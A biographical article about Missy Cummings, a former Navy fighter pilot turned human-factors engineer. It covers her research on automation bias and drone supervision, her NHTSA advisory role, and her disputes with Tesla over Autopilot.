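# Missy Cummings: Navy fighter pilot, engineer and critic of autonomous vehicles

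## From the Naval Academy to the F/A-18 and a doctorate, 1988–2004

Mary "Missy" Cummings (born 1966) is an American engineer who studies how people supervise automated machines. She was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and later became a professor at MIT, Duke University and George Mason University. She also served as safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US. Outside her field, she is best known as a critic of companies that sell automated driving.

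That field is human factors, the engineering study of how a machine's design affects the performance and errors of the people who use it. Most of her research concerns supervisory control, in which a person monitors and directs an automated system and steps in when needed, as an airline pilot does with an autopilot. Such supervisors are prone to mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or who is in control. Her later work on cars also depends on the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving, which advertising tends to blur. Driver assistance features steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver remains responsible for the car, whereas a self-driving car drives with no human inside responsible for driving it.

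### Flight training and the A-4

Cummings grew up around aircraft because her father was a Navy mechanic who worked on their electronics. She decided to fly when she learned at the US Naval Academy that women could be pilots, as she told Hyland for *AIAA Member Spotlight* (2016), a profile series of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The film *Top Gun*, which came out while she was a student there, confirmed her decision. She took a bachelor's degree in mathematics in 1988. She had wanted to study electrical engineering, but her superiors told her that she wasn't cut out for it, and she believed them, according to *Cummings speaks about life as U.S. Navy pilot* (2002), the student newspaper Campus Times' report of a talk she gave. She graduated 150th in a class of 1,500 and then came second in her class at flight school.

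Navy jet pilots have to prove that they can land on an aircraft carrier. Monash University's *Training Squadron Seven*, a list of women who trained in one Navy jet squadron, dates Cummings's first carrier qualification to October 1989, in a T-2 training aircraft aboard the USS *Lexington*, and her qualification in the A-4 Skyhawk, a small attack jet, to 10 June 1990. MIT News reported in a 2010 profile that Cummings first landed a fighter jet on a carrier in 1989, and that seconds later a close friend died attempting the same landing on the *Lexington*. The dates in the list suggest that her aircraft was probably the T-2, not a fighter, but they don't contradict the report of her friend's death.

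Her next posting was to an adversary squadron in the Philippines, whose pilots play the enemy in air combat training. Women could do this work even though they were barred from combat. "We were trained to be in combat, but couldn't be in combat," she said in the talk that Campus Times covered. A volcanic eruption (presumably Mount Pinatubo's in 1991) and a typhoon then destroyed the airfield. She used the interruption to study at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where she earned a master's degree in space systems engineering in 1994.

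### The opening of combat aircraft to women

The rules on women in combat aircraft changed in two steps while Cummings was between aircraft. Since 1948 a federal statute had barred the Navy from assigning women to aircraft on combat missions, and Congress repealed that ban in December 1991. The repeal permitted the services to use women in combat aircraft but did not require it, and the Pentagon kept its own restrictions while a presidential commission studied the question. In April 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin ordered the services to let women compete for those assignments. His order mattered more than the repeal for a pilot in Cummings's position because it gave her a seat in a combat aircraft. Profiles of her usually merge the two steps into the repeal of a "combat exclusion law" in 1993.

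In February 1994 Shannon Workman, who had trained in the same squadron as Cummings, became the first woman in a combat squadron aboard a carrier, according to the list hosted by Monash University. Cummings joined the first group of women to fly the F/A-18 Hornet, then one of the most technologically advanced fighters in service.

### Who is flying the aircraft

Moving from the A-4 to the F/A-18 changed how Cummings controlled her aircraft, and she has returned to the difference throughout her career. In the A-4, as she explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she directly controlled the ailerons and the rudder, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft and swing its nose from side to side. In the "fly-by-wire" F/A-18, the pilot's stick sends a signal to a computer, which works out what the pilot wants and commands the surfaces to move.

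Pilots usually have no reason to think about the extra step. When something goes wrong, though, the cause may be the pilot's input, the computer's interpretation of it, or a control surface that is not where the computer registers it. "You're not sure who's in control," Cummings told Physics Today. The pilot has to find the cause largely from what the same computer displays.

Her most detailed example is a fatal accident that she described in 2021 to the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm. A fellow pilot was practising touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again without stopping. A warning tone sounded because one axis of the flight controls had registered an error. He pressed a reset button, as pilots had learned to do almost by reflex. The software restarted and set its centre point for the rudder back to zero while the rudder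 itself was out of its limits. The aircraft flipped over and killed him in front of his fiancée.

Cummings classes this as mode confusion, because the pilot believed that the aircraft was in a safe mode when it was in a failed one. The information that could have corrected him was several layers down in a menu, and a pilot alone in the cockpit had no time to look for it. She says the official report attributed the accident to pilot error. She concedes that he might have been able to figure out the problem, but objects to the finding because the design had "set up" the pilot to fail. The disagreement is mostly about which part of the sequence of events to blame, and much of human factors engineering consists of arguing for her side. She gives neither the pilot's name nor the date, which makes it hard to compare the investigators' reasons with hers.

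Her figures for the total number of deaths call for more caution because they vary. She told the McKinsey Global Institute that in the three years she flew fighters, one person a month died on average, always in training. Five years later she repeated the rate to Physics Today and attributed all the deaths to problems between human and machine. In 2013 she had told the radio programme behind Studio 360's *Making Friends with Drones* that she lost "probably" two dozen friends during her whole time in the Navy, through poor design or a misunderstanding of what the system was doing.

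One death a month for three years makes about 36, which is compatible with two dozen friends, since she would not have known everybody who died. But she has not said whether the monthly rate refers to her own squadrons, to all F/A-18 units or to naval aviation as a whole, so it cannot be checked against official accident totals. The graph printed with the Physics Today interview shows accidents worldwide falling since the 1970s, with short-term rises in the 1980s and 1990s. It cannot be used to check her figures either, because it covers only aircraft certified to carry six or more people, and an F/A-18 carries one or two. The figures are best read as a pilot's recollection of a dangerous period. The claim that every one of the deaths came from human–machine interaction is the weakest part of her account, because official investigators disagreed with her in the one case she describes in detail.

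### *Hornet's Nest* and her resignation

Cummings (1999) described these years, and the discrimination and hostility she met, in her memoir *Hornet's Nest*. Her call signs, or aviator nicknames, were Medusa and later Shrew. "Guys hated me and made life very difficult," she told MIT News a decade after the book came out.

In her 2002 talk, she said the squadron she joined opposed women fighter pilots so strongly that its members went as a group to petition Congress against letting them into combat. Colleagues called her a feminist and "not a team player". She admitted she had been as cocky and arrogant as the men. She remembered nobody being civil to her for three years, after which she resigned, as did five of the other women in her class of eight. She described this as society's problem as well as the Navy's.

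All of this is Cummings's account. The wider history makes it plausible but doesn't verify it. An Air University Press review of Bjorkman's history of women in American military aviation describes acceptance of women as rising and falling in cycles up to 1995, and stresses that both men and women worked to change the policy. This is consistent with Cummings meeting hostility in one squadron, but her experience there may not represent the whole Navy.

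Cummings has given several reasons for her change of career. In IHRIM's *Interview with Missy (Mary) Cummings*, from 2020, she said that she loved flying but could see, as a mid-grade officer, that her career was not going anywhere against that much resistance. Elsewhere she has stressed the accidents. According to Studio 360, she was also motivated by realising that better satellite navigation would eventually make her job unnecessary. These reasons fit together well enough, because the resistance explains why she left the Navy, and the accidents and the new technology explain what she chose to study afterwards.

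Accounts of her career also differ on how long she flew, mostly because they include different parts of her service. George Mason University's biography, *Mary (Missy) Cummings*, lists her as a naval officer and military pilot from 1988 to 1999. Those eleven years cover her whole service, including flight school, the master's degree and a final tour as a teacher. She told the McKinsey Global Institute that she flew A-4s and F-18s for "about ten years", with graduate school in the middle. The nine years given in Physics Today make sense if the final teaching tour is excluded.

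The same magazine says she became a fighter pilot in the 1980s, which is too early. She was still qualifying in a trainer in October 1989, and women could not join combat fighter squadrons before the 1993 order. Her three years in the F/A-18 were therefore in the mid-1990s.

### A doctorate on redirecting missiles

The Navy assigned her to Penn State for the rest of her contract to teach student officers, and there she discovered that she liked teaching and was good at it. She then taught engineering at Virginia Tech and took leave to study at the University of Virginia, where she earned a doctorate in systems engineering in 2004. Her thesis, about a job that nobody yet held, was titled *Designing Decision Support Systems for Revolutionary Command and Control Domains*.

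The US Navy fires Tomahawk missiles at land targets up to about 1,000 miles away. Crews could not change the course of older versions after launch, but a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, would accept a different target in flight. The Navy envisaged as many as 128 missiles in a single strike, some of them circling until a target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it begins to transmit. Someone would then have to decide quickly which missile to divert, weighing the new target against the one the missile was already heading for.

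Designers of such systems normally start by studying the people who do the work, but in this case nobody was doing it. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper from the project, is named after this problem. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain got round it by mapping the decision itself. A decision ladder is a diagram that shows the steps from an alert to an action and what the decision-maker knows after each one. It applies whether a person or a computer performs the step, so a designer can use it to work out what knowledge a person would lose if the computer took a step over.

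For the Tomahawk, the answer differed by step. Finding the missiles that could reach a new target means applying rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel and the right warhead. With 128 missiles in the air, that search would overwhelm a person, and a computer can do it without hiding anything the controller needs. Choosing the best of those missiles is harder to automate, because the controller might have information the program lacks. The controller might know, for example, that an intelligence agency expects a second target to appear soon. If the computer still recommended a missile, the controller might show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

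Cummings and Guerlain tested for this with 64 engineering students and a paper mock-up. Each student saw a table of missiles and targets and had to circle the right missile while a classmate timed the decision. In one trial the table also had symbols ranking the candidate missiles by how well they fitted the target. This computer advice was wrong for half of the students, because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not consider.

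The advice made decisions faster (p < .001) but not more accurate overall (p = .222), and the students made significantly more errors when it was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). They took no longer over bad advice than over good, as one would expect if they were not checking it. The result is only suggestive, and according to the paper, the test does not establish cause and effect. The students with bad advice also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder whatever the computer recommended.

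The finding still shaped the design of the next prototype. On a ten-level scale of automation, where level 1 means no help from the computer and level 10 means that the computer ignores the human, the prototype used level 7 for finding the candidate missiles, so the computer did the search and reported the result. It used level 1 for choosing among them, so the computer made no recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain presented this as a cautious starting point that they would revisit after more testing.

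Forty-two Navy subjects then tried a working simulator, with a map on one screen and the decision table and a chat window on the other. The chat window was there to measure workload, since people with less attention to spare took longer to answer questions in it. Cummings (2004) reported an unexpected result in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. The instructions repeatedly ranked chat last among the subjects' duties, but many answered their messages before dealing with urgent retargeting. Those who did so tended to score lower overall, though the correlation was modest (−0.29, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in scores), and Cummings called the analysis exploratory.

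The project also produced an estimate that one person could handle up to twelve missiles under experimental conditions, which Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) reported in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. One person could handle that many because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operator only had to decide where they should go. By 2007 Cummings was at MIT, studying how many drones one person could handle.

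## Research on supervising drones at MIT and Duke, 2004–2021

In 2007 the Predator and the Shadow, two heavily used US military drones, each needed a crew of two. The Pentagon wanted one person to control several drones instead, as Cummings and her MIT colleagues explained in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. Much of her research at MIT and later at Duke University examined how much one person can supervise and what goes wrong when that person has too much or too little to do.

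At MIT she directed the Humans and Automation Laboratory. Her group built simulated control stations and studied their users by tracking eye movements, mouse clicks and responses to alerts, according to MIT News in 2010. The Office of Naval Research and Boeing paid for some of the drone work. The laboratory also designed controls for robotic forklifts. Cummings described this project and others in *How to be a UAV pilot with just 3 minutes of training*, a talk hosted by Microsoft.

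Its successor was the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke. Cummings probably moved to Duke in 2013. *Driving drones can be a drag*, published by MIT News in November 2012, still described her as an associate professor at MIT, and sources from 2013 place her at Duke, though some biographies date the move to 2015. Duke promoted her to full professor in 2016.

### How many drones can one person supervise?

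Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can supervise at once the fan-out. Before Cummings worked on the problem, others had proposed a way to estimate it for ground robots from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator can deal with others, and NT/IT gives the number of others that fit into the gap. Adding the first vehicle gives the fan-out:

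FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose, for illustration, that each drone can fly unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time. The operator can deal with 90/15 = 6 other drones before the first one needs help again, so the fan-out is 7.

This is an ideal figure. It requires the operator to notice every problem at once, and it requires the drones never to need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that neither condition holds. People solve complex problems one at a time, so drones that need help together have to queue. An operator may also fail to realise that a drone needs help at all. Human factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Cummings and Mitchell added both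 delays together as wait time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example also waits 15 seconds per cycle, the fan-out falls to 90/30 + 1 = 4. To get back to seven without reducing the waits, engineers would have to double the time each drone can fly unattended, to 180 seconds.

The formula counts the time drones spend waiting as if it used up the operator's time, although the operator is busy helping another drone while they wait. The added term is therefore partly a penalty for leaving drones in a poor state. Cummings and Mitchell presented the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as a forecast of how many drones a particular person could control.

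To measure the waits, they asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were active-duty officers or in officer training, nine had some experience as pilots, and none had operated drones in service. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The operators changed the plans when targets or threats changed, and most of them also had to give the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

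Cummings and Mitchell compared four displays, with three people using each. The simplest was a table of times. The second showed the same information on a colour-coded timeline. The third was a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

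Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed their problems, and 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

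Users of the display that recommended schedule changes unexpectedly became fixated on smoothing out the busy periods that the computer predicted. Following a recommendation sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere in the schedule. Meanwhile, the users lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

With only three people per display, that comparison is weak, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The experiment may also have overcounted unnoticed problems. The software recorded one whenever a drone needed help and the operator was inactive, so an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking before clicking could have counted as unaware. The large share of waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell attributed to lost awareness may include some of this thinking time.

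Later work supports their view that the original formula is too optimistic, but also suggests that adding wait time did not fully correct it. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of West Florida, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that existing fan-out models are often inaccurate. Perkins attributes their excessive optimism to variables that mix the robot's capabilities with the operator's behavior. Interaction time is one example, since a slow operator and a demanding robot both lengthen it.

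### Taking the flying away from the operator

The most direct way to raise the fan-out is to give the computer more of the work. In *Automation Architecture*, Cummings and her colleagues divided that work into three nested loops: keeping the drone in stable flight, navigating it, and managing the mission. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, so an operator who has to fly the drone by hand must put flying first and has little attention left for the route or the target.

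They then compared simulator studies by several research groups, all of which had automated the flying itself. With no other help from the computer, one person could handle one drone. Help with either navigation or the mission raised the number to two, and help with both raised it to four or five. One person could handle eight to twelve drones only when the computer could act on navigation or the mission without waiting for a person's approval.

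The pattern is plausible, but the comparison is rough. Cummings and her colleagues estimated the levels of automation afterwards, from studies designed for other purposes. The highest numbers for unmanned vehicles, eight and twelve, came from munitions and missiles that fly one way at high speed and leave operators little time to intervene. The maximum number of vehicles an operator can control may also be well above the number that works best. When Cummings's group modelled the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays in an air-defence mission, they found that one person did best with two to four drones, and that performance fell significantly beyond about five.

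The technology to automate a drone's basic flight control already existed in 2007, but some organisations still insisted that a human should "fly" the drone. Cummings and her colleagues called this more a cultural problem than a technological one. In her best-known demonstration of this kind of automation, the user directed a one-pound helicopter with four propellers and a camera by tilting an iPhone in the direction it should go. The helicopter navigated with its own sensors and sent back maps, video and photographs.

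MIT News reported in 2010 that people needed three minutes to learn the system. In the test, participants in one building flew the drone in another building, positioned it in front of an eye chart and read the chart through its camera. Some achieved the equivalent of 20/30 vision, slightly worse than normal, and the drone never crashed. Cummings contrasted this with spending $1 million to train somebody to get a picture.

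The test showed that beginners could point a flying camera at something without learning to fly. Because the participants had no weather, other aircraft or weapons to deal with, it did not show that three minutes could replace a military drone pilot's training. Navigation may also have been easier than in the field. According to MIT News, the app sent GPS coordinates to the drone, but GPS is unavailable in most indoor spaces, so the indoor test presumably used another source of position data. Outdoor trials at up to 500 feet were still to come, and the group had no plans to deploy the app.

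Cummings still saw a role for people in controlling drones. In another MIT project, a person guided software that divided search, tracking and attack tasks among a team of drones. Human guidance improved the team's performance by up to 50%, according to MIT's *AeroAstro* (2011), her department's annual magazine. It made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

Her group found a similar division of labour on aircraft carriers, where crews planned the movement of aircraft by pushing small models around a table. The MIT planner projected a virtual deck onto a tabletop and let the operator guide the scheduling software. The operators' rules of thumb worked well on ordinary days. When several things went wrong at once, such as catapult failures, the operation went better if the software helped them watch for safety violations and make critical decisions.

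### Accepting the computer's answer

Giving the computer authority to act makes it more important that the operator can catch its mistakes. Cummings developed this argument in a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decisions. The same concern was behind the experiment in her Tomahawk research in which students made more errors when the computer's advice was wrong. The students had about an hour and a half of training, and Cummings and Guerlain excluded six others who did poorly in a quiz on the display, so it is unlikely that the students made these errors simply because they didn't understand the symbols.

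Sarter and Schroeder's experiment on pilots, which Cummings and Guerlain cite, gives firmer evidence because it included a comparison with pilots who had no advice. The pilots had to respond to ice building up on their aircraft. Those with a computer aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays show the state of the aircraft without recommending an action, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

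Cummings and her colleagues saw the same danger in the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. The system would fire unless its operators vetoed the decision within about 15 seconds. But the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators lacked training. These problems could have led to the same outcome even if the operators had been sceptical of the computer, so the shootdowns are poor evidence of how much automation bias contributed.

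Researchers also disagreed about whether a veto is enough. Ruff and colleagues found that people supervising up to four drones performed best, and were most aware of the situation, when the computer needed their approval before acting. Cummings and Mitchell found in 2006 that giving the operator only a veto could improve performance in scheduling and carrying out tasks. In *Automation Architecture*, Cummings and her colleagues accepted a veto for tasks like shutting down a reactor close to going critical, where a fast response matters most, but considered it dangerous in military command, which involves much more uncertainty.

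Her own experiment used students and a paper display, so it cannot show how often trained crews make such errors. Training does not remove the problem, however. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus's and Boeing's design philosophies and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) also treated the problem as an ethical one and urged designers of military systems to consider accountability while designing the interface.

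### Too little to do

When automation works well, operators can have too little to do rather than too much. In 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots flew 150 miles past their destination because they were not paying attention. Predator crews worked shifts of up to 12 hours and spent much of that time watching and waiting. Cummings told MIT News that a crew might keep a drone above one house until somebody arrived or left.

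*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) recreated these conditions in four-hour sessions. Each participant supervised four simulated drones, told them where to search, labelled targets as hostile or friendly by a colour code, and ordered attacks on the hostile ones. The system needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers filmed the participants and noted when they turned away from the screen to check their phones, read or get a snack.

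On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. Most also did more than necessary, spending 11% of the time operating the simulation when it required only 5%. The person who paid the most attention scored highest. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% lower, because he switched back to the drones often enough to help when needed.

The experiment doesn't establish that a little distraction improved operators' performance, although MIT News reported that it did. The researchers varied how often the drones needed input, but the participants chose their own distractions, and the most attentive person got the best score. Able operators may have tolerated distraction without benefiting from it. The paper's more modest claim is that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

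Conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the simulation, but Cummings suspected that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon, which would complicate choosing drone crews. The simulation could not show whether this was true, because participants were destroying coloured targets for points.

Her group also tried using alerts to bring back wandering attention. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. A control station would therefore need some way to tell the two groups apart.

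Measuring brain activity is one possible way. *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, by Boyer, Cummings and colleagues, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to track changes in the brain's blood oxygen. Participants did a long, dull missile-defence task, and then the workload suddenly increased. Those who were least engaged at that point showed a weaker brain response and performed worse. This makes the runner-up's success in the drone study less reassuring. He could manage with periodic checks while the demands stayed low, but a real mission may become busy without warning.

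The problem also affects people who are controlling the car themselves. Cummings told Physics Today that her team measured drivers' brain activity during four hours in a simulator, and that it dropped on average after about 20 minutes. She concluded that a car that relies on its driver to step in needs to detect whether the driver is paying attention. She did not say how many people took part or how much their driving suffered, and a drop in brain activity does not by itself show that a driver would react too late.

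A separate simulator study, *Mind the road* (2025), compared an hour of manual driving with an hour of partly automated driving. Electrical recordings of the brain showed signs of growing fatigue in both, and more with the automation on. This supports the finding that attention fades during driving, but not her figure of 20 minutes.

At Duke, Cummings moved further towards vehicles that carry the public. In *Drones, Bots And Flying Cars*, Cummings (2017) named two main lines of research. One was explainable AI, which aims to help people of all backgrounds understand what an algorithm is doing. The other was the design of dispatch centres for driverless cars, flying cars and automated trains. She gave the example of a driverless car with no steering wheel that gets stuck in the middle of traffic. What she called a "super-dispatcher" would have to deal with it remotely while supervising the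 rest of the fleet.

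## Adviser to the US car safety regulator and the dispute with Tesla

On 15 March 2016, Cummings told the US Senate Commerce Committee that driverless cars were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". The other witnesses on the committee's list for the hearing, *Hands Off* (2016), came from Google X, General Motors, the parts supplier Delphi and the ride-hailing company Lyft.

### What she asked the Senate for

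In her written testimony, Cummings (2016) supported research on self-driving cars, partly because human drivers are easily distracted, but she objected to the rush to sell them. The cars struggled with rain, snow and standing water, and could not follow a police officer's gestures. A $60 laser device could make them detect objects that weren't there. She also predicted that people would climb into the back seat when they thought their car was on "autopilot".

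She wanted NHTSA to lead a testing programme that covered "corner cases", the extreme conditions a car might have to operate in. She also wanted manufacturers to disclose how they had tested a self-driving car, and publish the data for outside experts to check, before anyone certified it. Her model was aviation, where regulators would not let an airliner land itself without verifiable test evidence. In the meantime she backed California's rule that a human must sit in the driver's seat. She doubted that NHTSA, or any other agency, had enough people who understood the technology to do what she was asking.

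Google had advertised two million miles without an accident. Cummings replied that New York's taxis cover that distance in a day and a half. She also cited an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The number is large because fatal crashes are rare. At about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate at the time, human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of causing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Minor crashes are much more common, so a company could measure their rate over far fewer miles.

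Cummings later described the testimony in broader terms. In a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that she had "pleaded" with the committee to regulate AI in vehicles, weeks before Joshua Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot. The 2016 statement itself called for testing, disclosure and leadership from NHTSA, and mostly concerned self-driving cars, whereas Autopilot is driver assistance.

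### Her criticism of Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. In a 2014 article with Jason Ryan, which she attached to her testimony, Cummings had explained why such combinations worried her. They argued that a person who shares control with the car has to understand what the automation can do, what it is doing now and when to step in. But automation can bore drivers so much that they become distracted, as had happened with her drone operators. Even a fully attentive driver needs about half a second to react.

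She later called Tesla's Autopilot "exceedingly dangerous" and said she wanted Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, to reconsider it, according to the news site Verdict. In 2020 she found it laughable that Tesla had promoted the year of the robotaxi, because her laboratory's experiments showed that Autopilot "was not even close to being ready", as Bloomberg reported in *Tesla Fans, Musk in Uproar as NHTSA Taps 'Biased' Safety Adviser* (2021). She also criticized Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious package, which requires a responsible driver despite its name.

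Part of her objection was that Full Self-Driving relies on computer vision, software that interprets camera images. Musk had scorned lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and that several rivals used. Cummings explained in IEEE Spectrum that computer vision software guesses what is in front of the car based on the labelled images it was trained on. As a result, a shadow can make the car brake, and the car can behave differently on the same stretch of road when the sun is at a different angle.

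Adding lidar would not necessarily solve this. In another case from her article, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of a bus in March 2023 because its software rejected the lidar's correct detection of the bus. Her argument is therefore stronger as a warning about the software that interprets sensor data than as a case for one sensor over another.

### The appointment to NHTSA

On 19 October 2021 NHTSA confirmed that Cummings would become its senior adviser for safety (Shepardson 2021, Reuters). She came on a "temporary assignment" under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to The Drive. The act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities. Two months earlier, NHTSA had opened a defect investigation into Autopilot that focused on crashes into emergency vehicles.

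Musk wrote on Twitter that day, "Objectively, her track record is extremely biased against Tesla." Cummings answered that she would be happy to sit down and talk with him. By the following afternoon, a petition asking President Biden and several agencies to review the appointment had almost 10,000 signatures, Bloomberg reported. Some of Tesla's supporters harassed her and sent her death threats. Cummings later wrote that she accepted the job despite threats to her physical safety.

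Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg, whose department includes NHTSA, defended the appointment. "He's welcome to call me if he's concerned," he said of Musk. CNN reported on 28 October that Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), considered the attacks a "calculated attempt to distract from the real safety issues". The NTSB is a separate agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them.

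Cummings had sat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish supplier of car technology, since 2018. She resigned and sold all her shares in October 2021, before starting at NHTSA. In January 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the agency had required her to recuse herself from any matter related to Tesla.

### Was there a conflict of interest?

Her critics' best argument was her seat on Veoneer's board. Veoneer promoted lidar, and a finding by NHTSA that camera-based systems were unsafe would probably have increased demand for it. A director who owned shares could have profited. Cummings also had other links to the industry. In 2016 she told the Senate that she had done driving research and made technology recommendations for manufacturers including Ford, Nissan, Toyota and Google X.

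Selling the shares meant Cummings could no longer profit from Veoneer, but it did not settle concerns about her existing views on Tesla. Teslarati, a site sympathetic to the company, pointed to years of her negative Twitter posts about Tesla, its cars and Musk. A CleanTechnica writer (2021), who supported Tesla and whom Cummings had blocked on Twitter, worried that NHTSA would watch Tesla closely while ignoring other accidents.

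The posts strongly suggest that she had made up her mind about Autopilot before she took the job. They do little to show that Veoneer's money had influenced her, because her article with Ryan had raised the same concerns about shared control four years before she joined the company's board. The NTSB independently reached a similar view after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, concluding that Autopilot's way of checking whether drivers were paying attention was ineffective.

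Recusal is a more direct answer to the charge of bias, because an official who takes no part in a decision cannot slant it. It works less well for general rules on driver assistance, which would affect Tesla as well as other carmakers. It also meant that NHTSA could not use her expertise in its largest dispute over driver assistance. The agency eventually found that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading. Cummings held both views, but the investigation began before she arrived, and if the recusal worked as reported, she had no part in the findings.

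### Crash reports and complaints

In 2021 NHTSA began requiring makers of automated cars to report crashes. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that her time at the agency gave her a "ringside view" of how AI performed in vehicles. One prominent problem was phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. In May 2022 the agency told Tesla it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. Cummings later cited this exchange, though her recusal should have kept her out of it. She also wrote that self-driving cars appeared to have rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of cars with human drivers.

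Crash reports and complaints cannot establish such a rate by themselves because they do not count the miles the cars drove. Analysts must get the mileage elsewhere, and Cummings's article gives none for her comparison. Where the cars drive also matters, since a robotaxi in city traffic is more likely to be hit from behind than a car on an empty highway. Experts had first blamed phantom-braking crashes on drivers who followed too closely. Cummings took the growing number of reports as evidence against this, but the number would also grow if more of these cars were on the road.

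### *Benavides v. Tesla*

After leaving NHTSA, Cummings could testify about Tesla again. Her most prominent case was a federal trial in Miami in July 2025 over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no warning and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

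Cummings gave evidence for Angulo and Benavides Leon's family. She argued that Autopilot was defective in three ways and that Tesla had failed to warn and train its drivers. Tesla asked Bloom to exclude her opinions as unreliable, though it did not dispute her qualifications.

Her first criticism was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual restricted its steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Tesla could have prevented this with geofencing, which uses the car's location to decide where a feature is available. Tesla replied that in 2019 only General Motors could geofence, and only for a system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

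She also faulted the car for monitoring its driver by sensing force on the steering wheel. She thought a camera watching the driver's face would have been a better check. Tesla answered that the car had detected McGee's hands during the last 20 seconds, so a late warning about missing hands could not have mattered. But McGee had a hand on the wheel while he was looking for his phone, which illustrates her point. In three months of ownership, he had lost the use of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

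The third alleged defect was that the car failed to warn of obstacles it had detected or brake for them. Cummings could not specify how Tesla should have designed the system, and said that was a question for its engineers. This left her engineering argument incomplete, but under Florida law the plaintiffs did not have to offer a better design. They could win by proving that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

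Cummings had the least evidence for her opinion on warnings. She acknowledged that she had no scientific study or empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. She relied partly on a Tesla survey in which nearly 7% of respondents thought the name meant the car could drive itself, which suggests that most people did not take it that way. McGee's testimony supports both sides. He expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, but he knew that it would not stop for signs and that driving safely was his responsibility.

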